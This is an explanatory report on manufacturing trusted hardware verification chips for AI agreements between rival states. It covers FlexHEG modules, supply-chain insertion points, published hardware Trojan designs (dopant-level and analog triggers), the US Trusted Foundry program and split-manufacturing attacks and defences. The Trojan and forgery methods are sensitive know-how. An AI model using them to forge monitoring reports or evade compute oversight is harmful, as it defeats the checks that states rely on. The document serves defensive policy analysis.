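# Who should make verification chips that rival states must both trust

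## What a verification chip is, how chips are made, and what a manufacturer can hide

A verification module is a small security chip or device that records or checks how a state and its companies use their AI accelerators, the specialised processors used to train and run large AI models, of which Nvidia's GPUs are the best known. No agreement between states relies on one yet. Researchers propose them for cases where two rival states agree to limit some kind of AI work and each wants proof that the other is complying, but neither will let the other's inspectors read its models and code. A module next to the accelerators could supply that proof while keeping the models secret. Both states would have to believe its reports, and a factory in some country would have to make it.

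*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, borrows two terms from computer security for the parties. The prover is the state, with its companies, whose AI hardware is under scrutiny. The verifier is the state or body that checks the prover's claims. In a treaty between two powers, each would be the prover for its own hardware and the verifier for the other's. Either could easily have confidence in a chip it made itself, which is unilateral trust. The agreement needs mutual trust, which means that parties that distrust each other have confidence in the same chip.

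### Two kinds of module

The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, puts the module beside the accelerator. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned the main reports on it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which a tamper-proof enclosure holds the accelerator, its memory and a second chip called the guarantee processor. All data and instructions going in or out pass through the guarantee processor. It can encrypt them, count arithmetic operations, and sign a statement such as "this model was trained with fewer than X operations" without giving the exact figure. It signs with a private key stored in the module, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If somebody breaks into the enclosure, a separate circuit wipes the private key and can permanently disable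 the accelerator.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) lists 25 design goals, including readiness for large-scale use by 2027. That date now looks optimistic, because *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) still listed on-chip metering among the mechanisms that need research and development. Ansari also pointed out that a single guarantee processor is a single point of failure.

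A network tap works from further away, copying a random sample of the data that passes between accelerators or servers. Trusted computers later compare the sample with the work that the prover declared. Baker and colleagues estimate the traffic at about a terabyte per second between individual accelerators and about 100 gigabytes per second between servers. The tap takes only a sample because storing all the traffic would fill a one-terabyte drive in 0.1 to 10 seconds. Taps between servers are easier to install but capture less data. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that showing from the logged traffic that a cluster ran the declared code and nothing else is an unsolved problem.

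### Two opposite fears

The prover has to accept, at the most sensitive point in its data centres, a device that its rival has approved or perhaps built. It fears sabotage and spying, especially the theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Petrie and Aarne describe a module that disrupts accelerators when triggered by a signal or a timer, and a subtler one that introduces unpredictable errors to slow development, which they compare to the Stuxnet operation.

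The verifier, by contrast, worries that the module will report a permitted workload while a forbidden one runs. A state that helps design or build the device could leave a flaw in it that only its own engineers know about, such as an enclosure that is vulnerable to one type of laser attack.

The module sees sensitive data and holds the signing key, so whoever controls the internals of even one altered chip can leak the data or forge the signature. Which of these happens depends on who altered the chip. Petrie and Aarne observe that a data thief may need to compromise only one device, while a state that wants to escape restrictions across its whole fleet may have to modify thousands or millions. The prover therefore has reason to worry about every module, while the verifier has reason to worry mainly about tampering with most of them.

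Some protections don't depend on the chip. Baker and colleagues suggest that the prover keep the modules off the internet and physically limit how much data leaves them, which makes it hard to smuggle out weights or to signal thousands of devices at once. These measures protect the verifier much less, because a false report can be as short as a true one.

The FlexHEG proposals say little about manufacture. The interim report, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024), calls for a supply chain that all relevant parties can monitor to their satisfaction. It says random inspections and other measures should be enough, but doesn't go into detail. Petrie and Aarne go a little further and list some options. One is to run processors from several manufacturers side by side and compare their outputs, which would remove the need for a jointly trusted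 chip. Judging any of these options requires knowing what happens in the factory.

### From design to working module

Engineers first describe the chip's logic in a language similar to a programming language. Software translates this description into a network of standard cells, which are small ready-drawn circuits that each do one simple job, such as inverting a signal. The software then places the cells and routes the wires between them. The design team, the suppliers of bought-in circuit blocks and the suppliers of the design software all have access at this stage, and any of them could add logic. They also know which combinations of inputs almost never occur, and a hidden function triggered only by one of those combinations will stay inactive during ordinary testing.

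The result is a layout file, a geometric drawing of every layer of the chip, usually in a format called GDSII. Most design companies own no factory, so they send the file to a foundry, which makes chips to other companies' designs. Anyone who intercepts the transfer or gets into the foundry's file storage can edit the drawing. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, studied the simplest edit, which swaps one standard cell for another from the same library. A single employee with access to the files could make the swap, and the foundry's normal process would then carry it into silicon. In the four cell libraries they examined, they found pairs of cells with opposite functions that looked the same or nearly the same in electron-microscope images, and they used such pairs to design a backdoor for a small open-source processor. How often inspectors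 can catch a swap depends partly on the process node, the generation of manufacturing technology.

Next, a mask shop, which may belong to the foundry, turns the layout into a mask set, the plates that carry the pattern of each layer onto the silicon. Technicians first adjust the shapes to compensate for optical distortion, so the plates never match the customer's drawing exactly, and any comparison of the two has to allow for legitimate differences. Staff at the mask shop can alter any layer, but it is less clear whether one of them could do so alone. A former insider of the hardware industry told Baker and colleagues that many people would by default notice a change to the masks of an existing chip, because it needs several sign-offs, leaves a paper trail and must then pass physical tests. This seems to conflict with Dorschel and colleagues' account of a lone employee. The two accounts are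 compatible if the employee edits the file before anyone makes masks from it, so that the sign-offs approve the altered version. Sign-offs also protect a company from its own staff much better than they protect a foreign customer from a company whose government has ordered the change.

The foundry then builds the transistors on a wafer, a disc of silicon that holds many copies of the chip, in a stage called the front end of line (FEOL). Machines repeatedly coat the wafer, expose it through a mask and etch it. They also implant atoms of other elements, called dopants, which determine how each patch of silicon conducts. Process engineers can change the pattern, and they can also change the dopant or its dose, which alters how a transistor behaves without changing its shape. In the back end of line (BEOL), the foundry adds layers of metal wiring on top of the transistors. An insider at this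 stage could reroute or cut a connection, or wire up a circuit that someone else hid in the transistor layer.

During wafer test, a machine touches needles to each chip's contacts, sends in signals and compares the responses with the expected ones. Testers can pass a chip that should fail, or leak the test patterns to an accomplice earlier in production, who can design around them. A saw then cuts the wafer into separate chips, and from this point a dishonest worker can swap a chip instead of altering it. Packaging mounts the chip on a base, adds its external connections and seals it, so the packaging house can substitute or add a part. The final test repeats many of the earlier checks on the sealed product. Then, during provisioning, an operator loads the chip's identity, keys and certificates. An operator who keeps a copy of a private key can sign false reports on any computer, even if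 the factory built the chip faithfully.

### Trojans that leave little to see

A hardware Trojan is a deliberate, hidden change to a chip that leaks data, weakens security or causes failure. Two published designs show how small a Trojan can be.

*Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2014), an extended version of a paper Becker presented at a cryptographic hardware conference in 2013, describes a Trojan made by changing the dopant in selected transistors so that they stay permanently on or off. The attacker adds no circuits and moves no wires, so the metal and polysilicon layers look exactly as the designer drew them. Schneier, in *Surreptitiously Tampering with Computer Chips*, noted that an attacker can do this as late as mask generation.

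The main target was a random number generator modelled on one in Intel's processors. Such generators produce the random numbers used to make secret keys. The output stage holds two 128-bit numbers, *c* and *k*. It encrypts *c* under the key *k* to produce each output, then adds one to *c* and repeats. The Trojan fixes all of *k* and all but *n* bits of *c* at values the attacker chose. The output still looks random to anyone else, because good encryption scrambles even a nearly constant input. But the attacker knows the fixed values, so he has only 2ⁿ possibilities to try, instead of 2¹²⁸ with an unmodified generator. With *n* = 32, he has about 4.3 billion possibilities, which an ordinary computer can try quickly. Becker reports that the output at this setting still passes the standard suite of randomness tests from NIST, the US standards institute.

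Freezing 128 bits of *k* and 96 bits of *c* means altering 224 storage cells. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) gives the change in each cell as 4 transistors out of 32, so the total is roughly 900 transistors. There is no trigger because the weakness is always present.

On start-up, the chip tests itself by feeding a fixed input through the generator and comparing a checksum of the output with a stored reference. But many different outputs share one checksum, so the attacker can search for constants that give the right one. The generator got no other functional test, because wider test access would have exposed the secrets inside. A verification module would face the same trade-off between testing and secrecy. It would also be an ideal target, because either side could gain from planting a Trojan that made its generator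 predictable. The verifier's side could work out the keys that protect the prover's data, and the prover's side could work out the module's signing key and forge reports.

*A2* (Yang, Hicks and colleagues, 2016) describes another approach, a Trojan whose trigger is built from analog parts. Attackers face a dilemma, according to the paper's conference slides. A Trojan that waits for a rare trigger needs extra logic, and that bulk makes it detectable by visual inspection or by measuring side effects such as power draw. A Trojan without a trigger is small, but it is always on, so analysis and testing can find it. A2 avoids the bulk by replacing the hundreds of logic gates in an ordinary digital trigger with a capacitor and a few transistors. These are packed into a single cell that fits into empty space in an otherwise finished layout.

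The capacitor draws a little charge each time the signal on a nearby wire switches. In normal use the wire switches too seldom to fill the capacitor, and the charge leaks away. A program that makes the wire switch rapidly and repeatedly fills the capacitor, which then forces one storage cell to a value the attacker wants. That cell can be the bit that records whether the running program has full privileges on the processor. The team built the attack into an open-source processor, had the chip fabricated, and showed that the attack worked.

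A verification module such as a tap or a guarantee processor reads whatever the prover's accelerators send through it. A prover who knew of such a Trojan might therefore be able to trigger it with the right pattern of ordinary-looking traffic, without needing a program to do so. Disconnecting the module from the internet would not prevent this.

Later work has made both Trojans easier to find. An analyst can detect changed dopants by stripping down the chip and imaging the contact layer as well as the metal, though *Two Countermeasures* calls this extremely difficult for large modern designs. Dorschel and colleagues also expect dopant-sensitive microscopy to be costly across a whole chip. To find dormant Trojans, *Trojan Awakener* (2021) uses laser logic state imaging, in which an analyst scans the back of a powered chip with a laser and reads from the reflected light which transistors are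 switched on. A designer can also add a circuit that monitors sensitive signals and interrupts the processor when they switch abnormally. Such a circuit has detected an analog Trojan in a fabricated test chip, but for rival states the problem is that the suspect factory also makes this circuit. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the existing countermeasures and concluded that none is sufficient alone.

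Both designs came from university researchers, and in 2014 Becker and colleagues wrote that nobody had reported a hardware Trojan in practice. Chips have come under suspicion even without a confirmed case. On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, an accelerator designed for the Chinese market to stay within American export limits. The regulator cited calls in the US Congress for location tracking in exported chips but offered no technical evidence in public. Nvidia denied that its chips contained any backdoor, but it had no quick way to prove that a chip with tens of billions of transistors was free of them. A verification module would be harder to defend against the same accusation than the H20, an ordinary commercial product, because the module is meant to monitor, and Petrie and colleagues propose location checks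 as one use of FlexHEG.

### What to ask of any arrangement

Every way of organising manufacture leaves somebody able to cheat. The first step is to identify who that could be, whether a whole national industry, one foundry, or the operator of the key-loading station.

The risk of a hidden Trojan also depends on which parties collude. In *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, a NIST white paper, Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues (2025) score the danger of Trojan insertion from 0 to 10. The score is 10 if the designer, the manufacturer and the integrator who combines the circuit blocks all collude. It falls to 8 without the manufacturer and to 6 without the designer. They regard the designer as more dangerous because a designer can pick the rarest trigger, while a manufacturer has to insert extra hardware that inspectors may notice. The scores show only which combinations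 are more dangerous, not by how much. The reasoning about manufacturers also fails for the dopant-level Trojan, which adds no hardware, so the ranking probably understates the danger they pose. More importantly, the ranking treats the parties as independent. Baker and colleagues assume that a government can direct designers, manufacturers, cloud providers and users together against the verifier. On that assumption, two companies under one government count as a single party, and an all-domestic supply chain starts at 10.

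Stripping a finished chip down layer by layer destroys it, so inspectors can examine only a sample and must infer the rest. If a fraction *f* of the chips is altered and inspectors open *n* at random, the chance that they miss every altered one is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. If they open 300, that chance is about 5 percent when one chip in a hundred is altered, and 99.7 percent when ten in a million are. Sampling therefore suits the verifier, who fears widespread alteration, much better than the prover, who can lose its secrets through one altered chip. The formula also assumes that inspectors recognise an altered chip when they examine it. If the change is in the masks, every chip made from them carries it, so opening one is enough, provided the change is visible.

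Finally, an arrangement has to work at scale. Baker and colleagues think that tight verification might require a sensor or tap for every accelerator in a data centre, which means millions of devices. Two delegations of experts can carry out a procedure on a few hundred chips, but the same procedure may be no use for a production run that lasts for months, because the factory has to remain as trustworthy throughout the run as it was on the day of the inspection.

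## National trusted foundries

A state can guard against a rival altering its chips by making them at home, in factories whose staff it has vetted. The United States has done this for military chips since 2004 under its Trusted Foundry program. It didn't design the program for treaties, but the program shows how much confidence a state can gain in its chips when no other state has to trust them.

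### How accreditation works

The Defense Microelectronics Activity (DMEA), an agency of the US Department of Defense (DoD), manages the program. DMEA's *Trusted Supplier Program* defines trust as confidence in one's ability to secure national security systems, gained by "assessing the integrity of the people and processes" that produce critical parts. DMEA accredits companies in eight fields: design, aggregation (combining several customers' designs for one production run), brokerage, mask making, foundry work, post-processing, packaging and assembly, and testing. In principle, accredited companies can therefore handle every stage from design to final test. There is no separate field for makers of design software or for operators who load keys into finished chips.

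DMEA accredits companies for specific activities and for a limited time. DMEA's *Microelectronics Trusted Source* (2018), a certificate for the defence contractor BAE Systems Electronic Systems, ran for two years and covered design, aggregation, brokerage, packaging and testing, but not masks or foundry work. It placed the company in Category 1A, the highest grade, which corresponds to the protection level DoD set for its most critical systems. A Category 1A supplier therefore does not necessarily fabricate chips, and a chip that is trusted from start to finish may need several accredited companies at successive stages of production.

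The requirements mainly cover people, buildings and data. *Building Mission Assurance with Trusted Suppliers* (Chesebrough, 2024), a presentation by a contractor that does outreach for the program, lists cleared staff and premises, a chain-of-custody plan, configuration management, process controls, and internal and external audits. Clearance means the US government has investigated the employees and approved the site for classified work. Chain of custody is a record of who held the design files, masks, wafers and chips at each step. Configuration management tracks every version of a file, so nobody can quietly replace an approved layout with another. The foundry company GlobalFoundries also had to show that it could receive and protect sensitive information to get its factory in Malta, New York, into Category 1A in May 2023 (GlobalFoundries, 2023).

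These measures deal fairly well with a dishonest employee or a foreign agent. Dorschel and colleagues imagined a lone worker swapping one standard cell for another. Here, that worker would need a clearance and would have to get the swap past version control. But the measures produce no evidence about any particular chip. DMEA infers that a chip is sound from its vetting of the people who made it and the way they work.

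It is hard to tell how well this works. Chesebrough names seven ways to compromise hardware, from foreign influence over a design company to tampering while a chip is being programmed, and claims that trusted suppliers mitigate all of them, but gives no figures. Figures would be difficult to get because a program that had stopped every Trojan would have the same record as one that nobody had attacked.

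Since 2012, DoD has required that chips custom-made for military use (application-specific integrated circuits, or ASICs) come from accredited suppliers. The rule is now in DoD's *Protection of Mission Critical Functions to Achieve Trusted Systems and Networks* (2024). But Blessing (2025), in *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025*, found that DoD has often waived it when an accredited supplier would have cost too much or taken too long.

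### One supplier for the newest chips

The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles US signals intelligence, opened its own chip laboratory in 1990 and had National Semiconductor run it. By the early 2000s the government also wanted access to commercial factories. In 2003 Deputy Defense Secretary Paul Wolfowitz called for a strategy to secure trusted chips, and in 2004 DoD and NSA set up the Trusted Foundry program with IBM as its only source of leading-edge production. Blessing describes a ten-year contract, but GAO's *Trusted Defense Microelectronics* (2015), testimony from Congress's audit office, describes an annual one, so it was probably a ten-year arrangement that DoD renewed each year.

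By 2007 the program had expanded to design, assembly, testing and packaging companies. Accreditation let them bid for government work but did not guarantee orders. GAO counted 64 accredited suppliers in August 2014 and found that none except IBM offered leading-edge technology that met DoD's needs.

Two months later IBM announced that it would hand its chip factories to GlobalFoundries, a U.S.-based company whose main investor was Mubadala, an investment arm of the United Arab Emirates government. The transfer went through in July 2015. GAO blamed DoD for not dealing with the need for alternatives, which the Defense Science Board, an advisory panel, had called urgent about ten years earlier. GAO warned that the department now faced difficult decisions that could delay weapons programs and raise their cost.

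DoD's position was weak partly for economic reasons. GAO explained that a leading-edge factory can cost several billion dollars a year, so its owner needs high-volume customers. DoD buys small quantities of unusual chips, some in technologies that no commercial customer still wants. Verification modules might be more attractive to manufacturers, since an agreement could call for millions of identical ones, but the order would still be small compared with demand from consumer electronics.

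The program continued under Emirati ownership. A government committee approved the sale after a security review, and DoD moved the contract to GlobalFoundries' American arm. This is a weak precedent for trusting a factory under foreign control, because the sites were still on American soil and under American law, and the Emirates were not a rival of the United States.

In 2018 GlobalFoundries made a commercial decision to stop pursuing process nodes below 12 nm, and the program could no longer guarantee access to the newest generation of chips. DoD still signed another ten-year contract with the company in September 2023. GlobalFoundries (2023) describes it as the third in a row of its kind and gives its value as $3.1 billion, which is a ceiling. HigherGov's *HQ072723D0003*, a page on a federal contract tracking service, shows that GlobalFoundries was the only bidder and that the first order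 was for $17.3 million. By the end of May 2025, about a sixth of the way through the contract, DoD had committed $188 million, or 6 percent of the ceiling. At that rate, the ten-year total would be roughly $1.1 billion.

For newer chips, DoD turned to Intel, which received $3 billion in 2024 for the Secure Enclave program. Blessing thinks this repeats the old mistake, because DoD has no good plan in case Intel drops its 18A process or stops making chips for others.

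Smaller accredited foundries change hands too. SkyWater reports that its Minnesota factory first reached Category 1A in 2010 and went through accreditation again in 2017, when SkyWater was founded. A statement by Commissioner Meador (2026) notes that in July 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission cut short its waiting period for IonQ, a quantum-computing company, to buy SkyWater. When an American foundry is sold, the US government can review the buyer and repeat its checks. A treaty that relied on the same foundry would need a rule for sales, and the rival state would want a say in it.

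### From vetting the factory to examining the chip

Accredited suppliers could not supply everything DoD needed. The U.S. Air Force's *MQA Report* says that the vast majority of chips in American military systems are ordinary commercial products, and that only the commercial supply chain can meet the demand. DoD therefore began work on Microelectronics Quantifiable Assurance (MQA), which aims to use measurable evidence about a chip's design, production and behaviour to judge how much risk remains, whoever made the chip.

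Some officials wanted this to replace accreditation. The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Department of Defense's Transition From a Trusted Foundry Model* (2022) quotes documents describing their plans to "replace outdated security protocols based on 'Trusted Foundry'". The policy that followed was more cautious. A framework that DoD presented at a conference of NDIA, a defence-industry association, kept trusted suppliers as the choice where available and offered quantifiable assurance as an alternative where they were not. In Instruction 5200.50, issued in June, DoD (2025) told DMEA to set criteria for what it calls evidence-based assurance. The evidence can include a chip's security features, test results and the use of best practices, according to a summary by Executive Gov, a trade publication. Blessing notes that the heads of DoD's component organisations can waive these requirements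 too.

NSA has worked out the approach in the most detail. Its *DoD Microelectronics Levels of Assurance Definitions and Applications* (2022) defined three levels, based on how much the country would suffer if the system containing the chip failed or an enemy subverted it, and on how critical the chip is to that system. NSA started with guidance for FPGAs, whose logic the user loads after manufacture. *DoD Microelectronics Guidance*, NSA's index of the series, lists the first two reports on ASICs under August 25, 2026.

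One of the NSA's two guidance documents on custom chips (ASICs) is a catalog that sorts threats into 18 categories, including design requirements, IT systems, design software and bought-in circuit blocks (IC News, *NSA releases guidance to address threats in ASIC development*). The other sets out best practices for Level of Assurance 1 and rates each threat by five factors: the access an attacker needs, the technical difficulty, the resources required, the value of the effect, and how reliably the attacker can aim the attack at a particular target, effect and time (Jamison, 2026, *NSA Issues New Guidance to Address ASIC Security Threats*).

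Rambus, a company that sells security circuits for chips, explains that under the Level 1 report programs must still use accredited suppliers unless they request a waiver. The report also calls for a program to run extra validation on any development or manufacturing done outside accredited companies. The program works through the threats at each stage, from the first requirements through mask preparation, wafer production, testing, key loading and delivery, and chooses countermeasures for them. These include restricting each engineer's access by role, protecting the computers used for design, and setting conditions that a design file must meet before it moves to the next stage. A program could therefore use an ordinary commercial foundry for the wafers and accredited companies for the rest, and run its own checks on the foundry's work.

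The guidance published so far does not fully cover a verification module. Level 1 is for chips whose failure would reduce an American capability but leave essential ones intact. A module that could hide the breach of a major treaty would arguably belong at a higher level, but NSA has not yet published the ASIC reports for Levels 2 and 3. The Level 1 report mainly covers packages with a single piece of silicon and leaves out the software that runs on the chip. It also treats confidentiality mostly as a separate matter, although the prover fears the theft of model weights most. But a Trojan that leaks weights alters the chip, so the report's methods for catching alterations would still apply.

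### Chinese and Russian schemes

China and Russia also steer sensitive orders to domestic suppliers, but much less is public about how they check those suppliers. In December 2023 the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center, a state testing body, published a list of processors and operating systems it had rated secure and reliable. All were from Chinese companies, and government procurement guidelines from the same month favour products on the list. The center approves products, whereas DMEA accredits the companies that carry out each step. The Chinese state supports the factories separately, through a national chip investment fund that began in 2014 and added a third phase of 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) in 2024. SMIC, the largest Chinese foundry, has state-backed shareholders.

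Russia keeps a register of domestically made electronics, which get preference in state purchasing. Its defence ministry also posts military representatives at suppliers' factories to accept or reject what they make, a practice that dates from Soviet times. This practice is closer to the American program than the register is, because it puts the state's own people inside the factory, although their traditional job is to check quality. Russia has much less manufacturing to supervise than the United States. Mikron, its main chipmaker, works mostly at 90 nm and above, and the designers of the more advanced Baikal and Elbrus processors relied on the Taiwanese foundry TSMC until sanctions cut them off in 2022.

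An American official would learn little from seeing a processor on the Chinese list, except that the Chinese government was satisfied with it. A Chinese official would learn just as little from a DMEA certificate.

### What a rival could use

If the United States offered to make verification modules at an accredited foundry for use in Chinese data centres, China would know that the US government had investigated the staff, approved the building and audited the records. These checks wouldn't rule out a change to the chip ordered by the US government itself. If anything, accreditation makes such an order easier to carry out, because the staff are used to keeping that government's secrets. The accredited designer, mask shop, foundry and packaging house could all be acting on its orders, which is the worst case on the collusion scale of Rekhi and colleagues. If the modules were for American data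 centres instead, China would be the verifier and would have to accept reports from a device that the United States, as the prover, had built for itself.

A threat that scores low on NSA's five factors for an American weapons program could score near the top for a treaty, even with the same chip and factory, because the factory's own government is now a suspect. The dopant-level Trojan of Becker and colleagues, for example, makes a chip's random numbers predictable. Access is the main obstacle for a foreign agent, who would need a cleared accomplice to alter the masks or the process at an accredited foundry, but the host government already has access. The attack requires modest resources, and its value is very high if the Trojan exposes the module's signing key. It would also be easy to target, because every verification module goes to a known kind of site to do a known job, whereas someone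 who tampers with a general-purpose chip may not know which machine it will end up in.

China could ask to inspect the work, but the program exists partly to prevent that. DMEA expects trusted suppliers to protect chips from unauthorised reverse engineering and from "evaluation of their possible vulnerabilities". A rival would need to do both before accepting a module. The two governments could authorise this for the one chip, and they would lose little by it if the design were public. Admitting foreign inspectors to the factory would be harder, because the same production lines may also make chips with classified military designs.

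Some of the program's methods would still be useful without the secrecy. The threat catalog is the easiest to adopt. Two delegations could go through its 18 categories together and agree on a check for each, and each could add threats it suspects the other knows about. They would have to redo the ratings, since NSA wrote its guidance for programs whose adversary is outside the government.

Chain of custody could also carry over to verification chips if both sides kept it. A rival would have to take on trust an American log showing that nobody opened a crate of wafers, but if each side put its own seal on the crate, each could check its own. Both could also record a cryptographic fingerprint of the approved layout file, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file, and compare it with the fingerprint of the file that reaches the mask shop. Technicians adjust the shapes after that point,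 so the fingerprint cannot prove that the masks are right, but it would rule out an earlier swap if each side computed it on its own equipment.

Process records, such as measurements of dopant dose and layer thickness, are harder to use because a factory that made an unauthorised change on its government's orders could falsify the records consistently. They become useful when the rival can pick chips at random, take them apart in its own laboratory and compare them with the records, because false records would then have to match the physical chips.

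The same test applies to quantifiable assurance, which is more promising for treaties than accreditation because it concerns the chip. A rival could reproduce some of its evidence, such as a test result on a sample, but would have to take the supplier's word for the rest, such as a statement that it followed best practices. The distinction matters less to DoD, which can send in auditors and prosecute a supplier that lies. Participants in a January 2026 NIST workshop called for common terminology and "interoperable trust models" in hardware security, according to NIST's *Workshop Report on Rolling Next-Generation Secure Hardware into Standards* (2026). They were thinking of the semiconductor industry, but rival states would need something similar before they could agree on what counts as evidence.

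A national foundry is still a sensible place to make equipment that only one side has to trust. The verifier could use one for the computers that analyse evidence at home. Each state could also use its own foundry to make one of a pair of modules, and the two sides would compare the modules' results.

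## Splitting production between two factories

Many of the factories that make the newest chips are outside the United States, and American intelligence agencies have long wanted to use them without trusting them. Split manufacturing is one way to try this. An advanced foundry that the customer doesn't trust makes the transistors and the lowest wires, and a trusted foundry adds the rest of the wiring. The untrusted foundry never sees the whole design, so it should be unable to tell what the chip does or where a Trojan would do the most harm.

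### What each factory sees

The designers draw the whole chip as usual. They split the layout file at one of the metal layers, which engineers number upwards from M1. The first factory receives everything below the split, makes the wafers and ships them unfinished. The second factory lines up its masks with the wires on the wafer and builds the remaining layers on top.

The first factory has a "sea of largely unconnected gates", as Knechtel, Patnaik and Sinanoglu (2019) put it in *Protect Your Chip Design Intellectual Property*. It can recognise each gate (a small circuit that does one logical operation, such as AND) but can't tell where most of the longer wires lead. The second factory has those wires but doesn't know which gates they join. Neither has the full netlist, the list of all gates and the connections between them.

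A low cut hides more connections from the first factory but requires a more advanced second factory. The first metal layer is about as fine as the transistors, so a factory that starts there has to be nearly as advanced as the one it is meant to replace. A higher cut lets an older and cheaper factory finish the chip, but reveals more of the design to the first factory.

*A Survey on Split Manufacturing* (Perez and Pagliarini, 2020) describes other limits on where the cut can go. In modern processes a factory fills a wire and the vertical connections (vias) beneath it with metal in one step, so the first factory has to stop after a complete wire layer. The second factory's vias must then fit on the first factory's top wires. In the simplest case this means *w* ≥ *v* + 2*e*, where *w* is the minimum width of those wires, *v* is the width of the vias, and *e* is the margin each via needs on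 each side. Advanced processes have more complicated rules. Memory blocks typically use four or five metal layers, so a lower cut forces designers to redraw them.

### IARPA's program and the chips it led to

Carnegie Mellon and Stanford researchers proposed the idea to the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, in about 2006. IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, took it up in 2011 as the Trusted Integrated Chips program. *Trusted Integrated Chips (TIC)* (Polla, 2011), presented at a briefing for bidders, proposed splitting production at the first or second metal layer, with 15 to 25 masks for the foreign foundry and 1 to 8 for the American one. The work would start at 130 nm and reach 22 nm within about four years. The goal was "near 100% assurance" that chips contained no malicious circuitry.

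Perez and Pagliarini found few designs that anyone had built. Vaidyanathan and colleagues made test chips at 130 nm, using GlobalFoundries in Singapore as the untrusted factory and IBM's plant in Burlington, Vermont, as the trusted one. One was a small memory chip. Ten measured samples ran at the same clock speed as a version made entirely in Singapore and took up a quarter less area, though the saving came from a better memory design, not from the split. Another was a digital-to-analog converter that performed as well as a conventional version, within measurement noise. A different team built an FPGA at 65 nm. The reported fault rate in such demonstrations was close to zero and the performance loss was about 5 percent, but these were small runs and are weak evidence about yield in mass production.

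Vaidyanathan's team published its results in 2014. A year later IBM handed its chip factories to GlobalFoundries, which then owned both the trusted and the untrusted factory.

In NDIA's *New Methods to Instill Trust in Commercial Semiconductor Fabrication* (2017), a joint working group of government and industry saw no near-term prospect for split production with an untrusted first factory. Each pairing of factories is in effect a new manufacturing process that somebody has to develop and qualify, and the owners have to share some of their most sensitive process information. Perez and Pagliarini were equally doubtful three years later, because foundries compete to have the best silicon and rarely cooperate.

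### Guessing the missing wires

Design software places connected gates close together, because short wires save power and time. This gives the first factory a clue to the missing connections, which Rajendran, Sinanoglu and Karri exploited in 2013 with a method they called a proximity attack. For each unconnected input, the attacker lists the unconnected outputs that could feed it, rules out any that would make a signal loop back on itself, which ordinary logic almost never does, and picks the nearest one left. The attack recovered 96 percent of the missing connections on average in ISCAS-85, a set of small public test circuits. But it relied on designers having divided the chip into blocks, and it was used only to recover the connections between blocks.

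The network-flow attack, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2016, also works on designs without blocks. It assigns a penalty to every possible connection and finds the set with the lowest total penalty that supplies every input, so it considers all the choices together rather than one by one. It also uses more clues. A cut wire usually points towards its destination, a small gate cannot drive a heavy load, and a connection that would keep the chip from reaching its clock speed is probably wrong.

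The results below come from Perez and Pagliarini's survey, except for the average over three cuts, which comes from *Raise Your Game for Split Manufacturing* (Patnaik, Ashraf and colleagues, 2018).

| Test circuit | Gates | Attack | Last layer the first factory makes | Missing connections recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c17 | 6 | Proximity | Not stated | 100% |
| c7552 | 3,500 | Proximity | Not stated | 94% |
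| c7552 | 3,500 | Network-flow | M1 | 13% |
| c7552 | 3,500 | Network-flow | M3, M4 and M5 (average) | 98% |
| b18 | 94,000 | Network-flow | Not stated | 17% |
| superblue1 | 847,000 | Proximity, by placement | M2 | 5% |

The height of the cut makes a very large difference for c7552. Size also protects a chip, and in 2019 Knechtel and colleagues noted that no attack had fully recovered a large design. But a saboteur may not need to recover the whole design. On superblue1, a variant of the attack that followed the wiring shortlisted the right partner for 82 percent of the loose ends, though it seldom picked the right one from the list. Researchers disagree about how useful a partly recovered netlist is.

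### Defenses and their costs

Wire lifting moves selected connections above the cut, so the first factory sees fewer wires and fewer clues. One scheme reduced the recovery rate on c7552 from 98 percent to zero, but increased area by 17 percent and power by 9 percent. On average across the small test circuits, it increased area by 9 percent, power by 11 percent and delay by 15 percent.

Misleading placement makes proximity a less reliable clue to which gates are connected. Scattering the gates at random works well when the chip is split at a low metal layer, but it can add up to 600 percent overhead. Sengupta, Patnaik and colleagues (2017), in *Rethinking Split Manufacturing*, tried a milder version that keeps connected gates apart by grouping unconnected gates, or gates of the same type. This cut the network-flow attack's success by a factor of 5.3 for a split at the first metal layer (M1)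 but only 1.7 at the third (M3), because the wiring between those layers brings the unfinished ends of each connection closer together again. Two of the three variants needed about 60 percent more area, and power rose by about half.

Patnaik and colleagues did better by randomly swapping connections in the netlist before placement. The software then laid out the wrong circuit, and they restored the right connections in the upper wiring. The network-flow attack recovered none of the swapped connections, compared with 94 percent of the missing connections in the unprotected circuits. The method added no area, but it raised power by 11.5 percent and delay by 10 percent on the small circuits, and power by 3.5 percent and delay by 2.7 percent on the large ones.

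A third defense locks the lower layers. *A New Paradigm in Split Manufacturing* (Sengupta, Nabeel and colleagues, 2019) adds gates that make the circuit work only with the right 128-bit key. Each bit comes from a tiny cell that always outputs 0 or always outputs 1. The designers scatter these cells at random, and the second factory connects them to the added gates. With the cut at M4, the network-flow attack got 51 percent of the key bits right, no better than random guessing. Power rose by 20 percent and delay by 6 percent, while area fell by 10 percent because the method also removes some of the original logic.

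### Stacked dies

Designers can also split a chip across separate pieces of silicon, called dies, and bond them together. Garg and Rajendran (2017) describe a version in which different foundries make wafers that each carry part of the netlist. Neither foundry has to build on the other's half-finished wafer, though the dies still have to line up. Patnaik, Ashraf and colleagues (2020), in *A Modern Approach to IP Protection and Trojan Prevention*, added disguised vertical connections between the dies to make it harder to work out how they connect.

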